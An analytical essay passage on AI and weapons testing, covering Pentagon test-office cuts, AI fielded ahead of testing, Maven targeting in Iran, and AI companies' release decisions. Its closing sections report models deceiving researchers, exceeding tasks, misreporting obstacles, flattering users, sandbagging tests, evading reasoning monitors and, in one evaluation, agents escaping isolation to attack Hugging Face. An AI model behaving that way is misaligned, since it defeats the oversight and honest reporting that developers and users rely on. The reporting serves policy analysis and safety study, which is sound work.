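The office oversaw between 237 and 266 programs a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024. In fiscal 2025 the number fell from 265 to 173. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. POGO gives figures of 251 before the cuts and 152 after, presumably because it counted on different dates.

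Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff each have more to do. In 2024 the office had about two programs for each authorized post, assuming it already had 126 posts then. It now has nearly four, with 173 programs and 45 posts, and it had almost six when it had 30 posts. These averages include administrative staff, so the people who follow programs each have more than the average.

In February 2026 the office covered only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to do more. The law does not explicitly place these programs under the office. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should, but made no formal recommendations.

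GAO warned that troops might receive weapons with undocumented faults. It based this warning largely on interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office, and it did not identify a weapon in which this had happened. But auditors would have trouble confirming such a case, because a fault that no tester recorded would not be in the files. It could take years of use, or an accident, to show whether the warning was right.

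The savings Hegseth claims are equally hard to check. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to him in August that, as of May 2026, the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganization (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). At $300 million a year, the savings would take more than three years to match what the Army spent on the Sergeant York.

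### The reports disappear from the website

On 30 July 2026 the director, Amy Henninger, restricted the office's annual reports to readers with a Common Access Card, the identity card that the Pentagon issues to its staff after a background check, according to The Straits Times. The Pentagon said it feared that adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports.

The concern is reasonable in principle, because harmless facts can be revealing when combined. But the restriction made little sense as a way to protect 25 years of old reports. According to POGO (2026), the files were still on the department's website on 17 August and only the links were gone. Foreign intelligence services had also had years to download them, so restricting future reports would conceal more.

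It would also be harder to reconcile with the law. The director must give Congress an unrestricted version, and a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. Greg Williams of POGO said he did not see how officials could get around this language without going to Congress. At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger promised Warren that the office's reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

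Officials had tried to restrict the reports before. They briefly removed the reports from the website after the September 2001 attacks, but still gave printed copies to news organizations. The Biden administration planned to label them as controlled information but backed down under public pressure, according to Lebanon24, summarizing a Responsible Statecraft article. Earlier in 2026, defense officials had used that label to block the release of GAO's annual F-35 report, for the first time in more than 20 years.

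### What Congress has done

Within three weeks of Hegseth's order, House appropriators asked him to explain the cuts. They said the need for independent testing was growing, especially in cyber and electronic warfare (Bertuca 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). In December 2025, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. It also ordered the office to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on the effects of the reorganization. The office missed that deadline and had still not reported by May.

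Warren and Norcross sent their letter on 12 August 2026. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August, including who had calculated the savings and whether manufacturers had helped choose which programs to drop. Military Times covered the letter five days after the deadline and mentioned no reply. Both are Democrats, and their party controls neither chamber, so they could not compel answers.

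The House passed its defense bill for fiscal 2027, *H. R. 8800* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The reports disappeared eight days later, so the bill's text could not have been a response to their disappearance. The Senate voted against taking up its own version. In September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final bill, according to POGO (2026).

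### Which protections have held

Funding has been the weakest protection. Before the cuts, the office's statute set no minimum budget or number of staff. A president who dismissed the director would have had to explain the decision to both houses of Congress, but Hegseth could cut three-quarters of the director's civilian posts without first explaining why to either house. The new duty to request "sufficient" money does not specify an amount, and the secretary initially decides what is sufficient. Lebanon24 reports that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027. If that secondhand figure is right, the duty has had little effect so far.

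The right to report outside the chain of command has held up better. The director can still send findings to Congress without the secretary's approval, and the office produced its annual report for fiscal 2025 after losing most of its staff. The staff also told GAO's auditors plainly that troops might receive weapons with undocumented faults, which suggests the layoffs had not frightened them into silence. But the right to report is less useful when fewer people are left to produce findings, and the office's missed deadline shows that Congress cannot always get a report when it asks for one.

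Mandatory publication failed in July 2026, although the law had not changed. The old reports remain available mainly because outsiders kept copies, which they cannot do for a report the Pentagon never publishes. The next report is due by 31 January 2027.

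## Military AI fielded ahead of independent testing, 2025–2026

In the historical cases, officials decided weapon by weapon whether to wait for trials, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a general order on AI. On 9 January 2026 he signed a six-page AI strategy memorandum to senior leaders and commanders of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026).

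### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, to work with AI companies so that their latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models. The order does not require every unit to adopt every new model, and it does not specify any tests for those 30 days.

He also told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress has not written into law. The board therefore cannot waive section 4171, which requires a major weapon to undergo operational testing before mass production. But a commercial AI model does not have to be manufactured, and once the Pentagon has a license, it can put the same model on a million computers in a day. Most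 of the rules on testing such a model are probably the department's own, which the board can waive.

Hegseth justified the hurry by saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers usually use "alignment" for how closely a system's behavior matches what its designers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word or estimate either risk. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he referred to the "impacts" of imperfect alignment instead of its risks, according to KJZZ.

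In terms of the earlier model, he was asserting that, for AI in general, fielding now is better than waiting, before anyone had estimated the chance of a serious fault in a particular system. The harm from a fault varies widely across the seven "pace-setting projects" in the strategy. GenAI.mil gives chatbots to three million military and civilian staff, and a bad meeting summary from one of them would waste staff time. Agent Network is developing AI agents to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it, where an error can kill the wrong people.

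The strategy also gives project leaders a reason not to pause for tests. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks projects by speed and impact, and the Pentagon is to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. But people may heavily use a tool that is often wrong if they seldom discover its mistakes. Hegseth also asked for benchmarks of models' "objectivity", but his concern was ideological bias rather than how often the models fail.

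### The officials' case for speed

Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future" and expects the side that learns faster to win. He wants operators to try new tools, report back "within days not years" and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Ukraine's drone units and manufacturers already work roughly this way.

In June, President Donald Trump argued in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that AI can protect American troops and make strikes precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, so delay would mean more deaths among both. He also wrote that competitors were deploying military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, contains a stronger version of this argument. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*,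 a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

Waiting also leaves troops with an older model. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and Trump wanted to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. This argument against waiting is stronger for AI than for tanks, because AI models improve so quickly that an untested new version may well be more reliable than the tested one it replaces. But a model that improves on average can still get worse at one task, and a unit that depends on that task needs to know if it has.

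Some obstacles to fielding a model have little to do with whether it works. Before software can run on a government network, officials must certify that it is secure enough, a step the Pentagon calls an authorization to operate. A commentary in War on the Rocks puts the time for a single authorization at 12 to 18 months. A model that its maker replaces every few months would be obsolete by the time it was authorized.

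Officials also cite savings in staff time. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said AI could cut the time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five (Fortune, 2026). His figures were an illustration, not a measurement, and staff can correct such a report before sending it.

Hegseth went further at SpaceX, where he said the department now treated barriers in test and evaluation, among others, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Two months earlier, he had used "operational risk" to mean the danger to forces that lack the equipment they need.

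### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June telling the military and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. The War on the Rocks commentary attributes a one-month deadline for new models to this memorandum, but the public text has none. The 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's January strategy, although the classified annex that Trump also ordered could contain a deadline.

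Trump gave testing more weight than Hegseth had. He required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system works as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust one also keeps working in conditions its designers did not intend. Trump ordered agencies to carry out rigorous testing but did not say that it had to come before deployment.

Trump set two deadlines related to testing. Officials had until 3 September to produce a plan for computing resources that included a range for testing national security AI, if Congress funded it. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard test methods to White House officials for review. War on the Rocks criticizes the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. That is a little unfair, because Trump did assign the job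 of writing the methods. But he did not say who should use them to test each new model, or who could object to the result.

### Why one trial soon goes out of date

When the Navy tested version 5 of its torpedo software, crews fired torpedoes running it at submarines dozens of times. The software had a fairly narrow use, and the results still applied to the software in the torpedoes when the final report came out. By contrast, a general-purpose AI model may be used to summarize intelligence in one office and rank targets in another, and its maker may replace it before the testers finish their report.

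If a trial and its report take nine months and the company issues a new model every three months, the report describes a model three versions old. Its findings may still help show where the new model is weak. But the commander needs to know which weaknesses remain and whether there are new ones, and cannot learn either from the old trial.

Test results on one task are also a poor guide to performance on another. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a benchmark of how often models make things up. Leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and the task, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Researchers designed the test to provoke errors, and newer models may do better. The wide range matters more here than any single figure, because a model's error rate means little without a specified task.

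AI can also fail in ways that make a small number of tests misleading. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told a congressional hearing in September that a small change in the input can produce a very different output, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). He added that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation. Engineers who test a torpedo at two ranges can make a fair guess about how it will perform at the ranges in between, but they have less reason to make similar guesses about an AI model.

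To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, testers need about 300 consecutive trials without a failure, assuming the trials are independent and representative. If, hypothetically, the Pentagon used a model for 20 tasks and received four versions of it a year, testing every version on every task to this standard would take 24,000 trials a year. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorized to supply models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. Testing one such model from each company would take 192,000 trials a year. No army could hold that many field exercises, although a computer could run that many written questions in a few days.

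### What repeated testing would involve

Testers would therefore have to automate most of the work and save trials with people for questions a computer can't answer. They could keep a fixed set of cases for each important task, hide it from the companies so they couldn't train models on the answers, and run it on every new version. They would run old versions on the same cases, so they could see at once if a model had become worse at recognizing trucks while improving at everything else. War on the Rocks says the Pentagon instead relies on benchmarks that the vendors provide.

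Passing those cases would not show how a tired analyst uses the model at three in the morning. Ordinary users still have to try it in realistic conditions, at least when the model gets a new job or its results change noticeably. The Pentagon applies a similar rule to defenses against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a policy under which the armed services do not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Unlike a jammer with a new antenna, which has one obvious change, a new AI model may differ everywhere at once, so testers would need the automated results to judge whether the change was material.

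They would also need to know when a model has changed. Trump's memorandum helps by requiring the government to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The Pentagon has set stricter rules for AI that writes software. Since 8 September, teams have had to record which models and versions they use, treat the code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as code written by people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The same instruction calls AI-assisted development a "significant force multiplier", so the Pentagon evidently considered speed and checks compatible.

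Someone has to keep checking the model in use and be able to go back to the previous version. Checking is easy for many tasks, since a reader can find a wrong date in a report. Targeting is much harder to check because investigators may never learn what was in a destroyed building. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military had limited ability to determine whether AI had contributed to the wrongful targeting of civilians. Continuous testing of a targeting system would depend on the people and records of the Pentagon's program for reducing civilian harm. In May the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the program had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee no longer met.

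### Maven in the Iran campaign

The US military used AI for targeting on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The commentary gives several figures, but they measure different things and some are better sourced than others.

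| Figure | What it measures | Origin given in the commentary |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets that staff generated and ranked with Claude and Maven | None |
| 13,000 in 38 days | All American strikes in the campaign | Pentagon data |
| 5,000 in a day | Later speed of targeting | Project Maven |
| 1,000 an hour | A goal for "high-quality" targeting decisions | Intelligence officials |
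| 60 percent, against 84 for human analysts | Objects identified correctly | Evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, 2024 |

Only the last row concerns accuracy, and it is two years old. In those evaluations Maven made 40 mistakes per 100 objects, compared with 16 for the analysts. The figures don't distinguish between missing a tank and mistaking a school bus for one, although the consequences are very different. The evaluations also predate the campaign in Iran, and recognizing objects is only part of choosing a target, so the 60 percent accuracy rate is not an estimate of how many targets there were wrong. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but War on the Rocks says there is no newer public data and no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed.

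A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, Maven's errors matter only when human reviewers miss them. For example, if a system suggested 1,000 targets and 100 were wrong, reviewers who caught 90% of the errors would miss 10, while hurried reviewers who caught half would miss 50.

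How many bad recommendations human reviewers catch depends partly on how much time they have. At the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 100 reviewers working separately and without a break would have six minutes for each decision. Psychologists have also found that people tend to defer to a machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias, and a model that writes fluently and gives exact coordinates may make this worse. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. She doubted that one person supervising several systems could always recognize a bad recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Her evidence supports the concern about time, but it comes from another country's war and includes no measured error rate.

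The War on the Rocks commentary also raises the opposite concern, that operators who distrust an untested model will stop using it. Both reactions could occur in the same army. A trial with real operators would show which was more common and would test the reviewers and the software together.

The Pentagon announced an investigation after a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The announcement does not establish that the Maven software helped choose the target, and the strike would be evidence about Maven only if investigators found that it did.

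The seven pace-setting projects could have provided newer evidence. Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate all of them within six months, by 9 July. According to War on the Rocks, the department missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

### GAO's review of ten projects

The Government Accountability Office examined whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. The guidelines are six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, one from each of ten parts of the department, and published the results on 14 October 2026. Some projects identify targets or process surveillance. Most officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, but four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would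 continuously monitor the system after deployment.

KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their projects "in an operational environment". A competent team should find some risks, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. The other four may have had safer projects or may not have looked for risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because Hegseth's strategy relies on finding faults after deployment.

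GAO also found that the Pentagon had too few people to help these teams. The division that promotes the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times. A council in which officials share what they have learned did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems in that period that the council could have helped with.

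GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the empty posts. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO argued responsible practices would help the department adopt AI faster. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. It had not acted on them by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganization.

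Since that reorganization, the Chief Digital and AI Office and the responsible AI division have reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board. The overseers of weapons testing were in a similar position before Congress created the independent test office. That office could examine AI models, but it lost much of its staff in 2025. War on the Rocks claims that nobody in the Pentagon can now independently evaluate general-purpose AI on the scale required. GAO's staffing figures are consistent with that judgment, though GAO did not measure the department's whole capacity for testing.

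*Laying the Groundwork*, published in October 2025 by the UK Ministry of Defence's senior officers for responsible AI, describes their progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice. The report makes it easier for outsiders to ask questions, but a ministry's account of its own progress is weak evidence that its units wait for test results.

### Waived tests and overruled advice

Public reporting on these programs describes no case in which testers advised against fielding an AI system and an official overruled them, though classified files could contain such advice. The documents do show that Hegseth authorized a board to waive testing rules and that the offices able to test AI are short of staff. Neither fact identifies a specific system that went into use without a specific test.

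If officials waive a test, testers may never form an opinion on the system, and there may be no list of faults for users to avoid and no warning to check later. When Maxwell sent the Pershings to Europe, his order at least recorded that the reviewers had not cleared them.

Officials could reduce this problem by recording what they waived and why. In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer a similar power to waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. But the officer must consult other officials and document the technical and operational reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Hegseth's January memorandum sets no such conditions for the Barrier Removal Board.

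The Pentagon has put the burden of justification on officials who refuse requests. An official who denies the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must justify the denial within seven days. Under the counter-drone policy, an official who refuses to let a unit use a system must explain why in writing. If the official makes no decision within 30 days, the unit notifies the secretary's office. These rules make it harder to block requests through inaction, a real problem in a large bureaucracy. They also make approval the easier choice for an official who is unsure, because approval requires no written justification.

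### The rule on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions, according to an official account of the 2023 version from DoD ManTech. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

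Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive by 3 September 2026. A week after he signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter what would protect troops if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Military Times still described the 2023 directive as current on 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline. The directive's senior review therefore seems to remain in force, though the Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing the change.

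It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The directive is also a department policy, not a statute, and Hegseth's January memorandum does not clearly exempt it from the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

People also disagree about which systems the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because there is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. A drone that finds and attacks a target by itself is the obvious case. The Pentagon says Maven only recommends targets and a person decides whether to strike. The senior review would therefore probably not apply to Maven, even if its users accepted nearly every recommendation.

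## AI companies' decisions to release or hold back a model

The Pentagon wants its staff to have new AI models within 30 days of public release, so it depends heavily on the tests that AI companies run beforehand. The same management at these companies usually employs the testers, hears their advice and decides whether to release the model, much as the American armed services did with weapons before 1983. Outsiders tend to learn of objections to a release only when employees talk to journalists or the company admits a mistake.

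### Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India, 2022

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review advanced models before their first release. According to a 2023 account by Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review and put several models, including GPT-4, through it.

But Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on the public in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without telling users or getting the board's required approval, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, and they reported that OpenAI had advised against the trial. If they are right, Microsoft overruled its partner, and the board's veto had no effect in practice.

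Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found complaints from the trial, dated November 2022, about problems like those that embarrassed Microsoft when it launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones. Semafor criticized the company for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned there. The trial had revealed the fault three months before the wider launch, but either the complaints did not reach the people in charge or those people did not act on them.

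Microsoft's framework for its most capable models, published in February 2025, leaves the final decision on release to executives, who receive the test results and a recommendation. Microsoft also reviews other companies' models before offering them to its customers. In August 2025 it limited xAI's Grok 4 to a private preview after testers who tried to provoke bad behavior reported "ugly" results, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025). Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hurried the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through the same process.

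### Google's release of Bard, 2023

Google was developing its Bard chatbot in early 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. Employees who tried it in February were scathing. One called it a "pathological liar", and another wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", according to SiliconANGLE (2023), citing Bloomberg. These messages are weak evidence by themselves, because someone at a company of Google's size will object to almost any product.

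In March, two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended in a written risk evaluation that the company block Bard, because they feared it could make dangerous or false statements, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Business Insider India. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, citing Bloomberg, reports that their director, Jen Gennai, overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders of other groups had taken part. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

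Bloomberg also reported that Google had told its AI ethics staff not to get in the way of new products. According to 9to5Google, a company spokesperson answered that Google was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. 9to5Google also credited Google with warning users that Bard might display inaccurate information. Bard did make false statements, as its reviewers had predicted, but so did every other chatbot of the time. Its errors are therefore weak evidence on whether a few more weeks of work would have helped.

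Under the Frontier Safety Framework it introduced in 2024, Google DeepMind checks its strongest models for specified dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. If a model reaches a threshold for one of these abilities, a governance body reviews the case that it is safe before general release. The framework would probably not have stopped the release of Google's Bard, because Bard's reviewers objected to its bad answers rather than to any extreme ability.

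### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, despite its own testers' doubts. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and let a small number of users try the update, and both gave good results. Some experts who had talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery. Its managers weighed the experts' impressions against the good results and launched the update, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the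 experts.

The experts had not formally advised waiting, so this is a weaker case of overruled advice than Bard. It is more useful as an example of a limited release that failed. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably rewarded the model for agreeing with people. OpenAI then judged the update partly by whether users liked it. The training and the trial therefore had the same bias, as the Mark 14 torpedo's depth control and depth recorder had the same error.

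OpenAI corrected the fault much faster than the Navy had. It started the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and by Sunday its staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to treat behavior such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned to let volunteers try some new versions before everyone else.

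### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

In 2026 OpenAI delayed several models, or parts of them. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

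On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment by experts, it built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

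OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, starting with a limited set of organizations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). It restricted the strongest cyber functions much more tightly. A small group of testers would get them first, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, and the company planned to offer them later to people who defend computer systems.

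These restrictions depend on imperfect safeguards. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would get past the model's refusals is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including software that scans for signs of abuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. It warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

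### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Later in September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem more mildly, saying the model did not meet the company's requirements for keeping to a task, getting authorization and communicating with the user (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*). In cancelling the release, OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to block launches over this kind of behavior.

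The delay probably did users little harm. They still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had launched two other models the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay was more awkward for OpenAI, which was raising money and competing with Anthropic for business customers.

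GPT-6.2 Astra has a fault similar to one that kept GPT-6.1 back. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report the company publishes with a new model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the cancelled GPT-6.1. But OpenAI evidently does not treat every shortcoming in how a model reports its work as a reason to delay release.

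In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing stronger models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's managers could choose when to begin and end this pause, whereas the old pledge would have bound them to conditions set in advance.

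### The case for gradual release

OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use "helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". The GPT-4o update supports this, because the company's tests missed the fault, which became clear after three days of use. OpenAI followed a similar policy in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, and looked for misuse along the way.

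However, people often fail to report a fault they enjoy. GPT-4o's flattery was one such fault, and people in the small trial liked the update. Other faults harm someone who never uses the model, such as the owner of a computer that a criminal breaks into with the model's help. The user has no reason to complain, and the victim may not know that a model was involved.

Another objection is that users have not agreed to be testers. Microsoft's users in India did not know they were trying an unreleased model. A company can answer this objection by asking for volunteers and telling them what problems testers suspect, but it can do much less for bystanders.

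Limiting the number of users also reduces harm less than companies might expect. In the earlier model of a small batch, a tenth of the units did a tenth of the harm. That is reasonable for a gun that jams, but a single malicious user may be enough for a serious cyberattack. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone able and willing to carry one out. A release to a million accounts would reach about ten such people. A release to 100,000 would still have a 63 percent chance of reaching at least one, and the company would have to cut it to 1,000 accounts to bring that chance down to about 1 percent. For this kind of risk, OpenAI's approach of choosing who may use the dangerous functions makes more sense than giving them to a random tenth of its customers.

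### Withdrawing a model

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, which the armed services cannot do with a rifle. To show how much this matters, the table applies the earlier formula to a trial that lasts only one month. As before, the chance of a serious fault is 30 percent and the trial's chance of catching it is 80 percent. The table shows how large the monthly harm from the fault must be, relative to the monthly benefit of a sound model, for waiting to be the better choice.

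| How long the fault keeps doing harm | Harm needed to justify waiting, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|
| 4 days, as with a hosted model that the company replaces | About 22 |
| 4 months, as in the first weapons example | 0.7 |
| 24 months, as with copies that nobody can recall | 0.12 |

The benefit of releasing a model early is only its improvement over the previous model, which users keep in the meantime. Given the figures, a company can reasonably release a hosted chatbot on less evidence than an army needs for a weapon, if the likely faults resemble GPT-4o's. The figures do not justify the same haste if the damage occurs all at once, because restoring the old version would not, for example, recover stolen data.

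Published model weights are harder to recall than rifles, which the Army could order units to hand in. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. Microsoft could stop offering R1 to its customers, but neither it nor DeepSeek could delete the copies others had downloaded.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also depend on hosting, because the company can monitor what the model does, stop a task or restrict an account only when the model runs on computers OpenAI controls or supervises. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without those checks and train it to stop refusing requests. Even a hosted release is not fully reversible, because another developer can train a model on the hosted model's answers. OpenAI strengthened its protections against such training in GPT-6.2, according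 to thezvi.

### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a torpedo, an AI model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested. Developers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it in its written reasoning.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 20 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 90 percent of tests. Testers will see violations in only 2 percent of their trials (0.1 × 0.2). Running more trials of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20 percent.

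One of OpenAI's best results for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret. The company set traps in simulated cyber tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The improvement may be real, since OpenAI had trained Astra to respect restrictions, but Astra may also have recognized some of the traps.

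A model could also hide its abilities. OpenAI's high-level biological tests of GPT-6.2 showed a slight decline, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. He offers this only as the best fit to the evidence, and different test methods could also explain the disagreement.

Testers can make trials look more like ordinary work, or use records of real tasks. They can also read the model's written reasoning, but according to the same system card, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading this monitoring in some tests. Evaluation awareness therefore strengthens the argument that some faults appear only in use. It is also a reason for more caution, because it makes a good test result weaker evidence that the model is safe.

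### Harm during the tests

Delaying a model's release until it has been tested protects people only if the test itself is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the cyber abilities of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in a brief independent investigation in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

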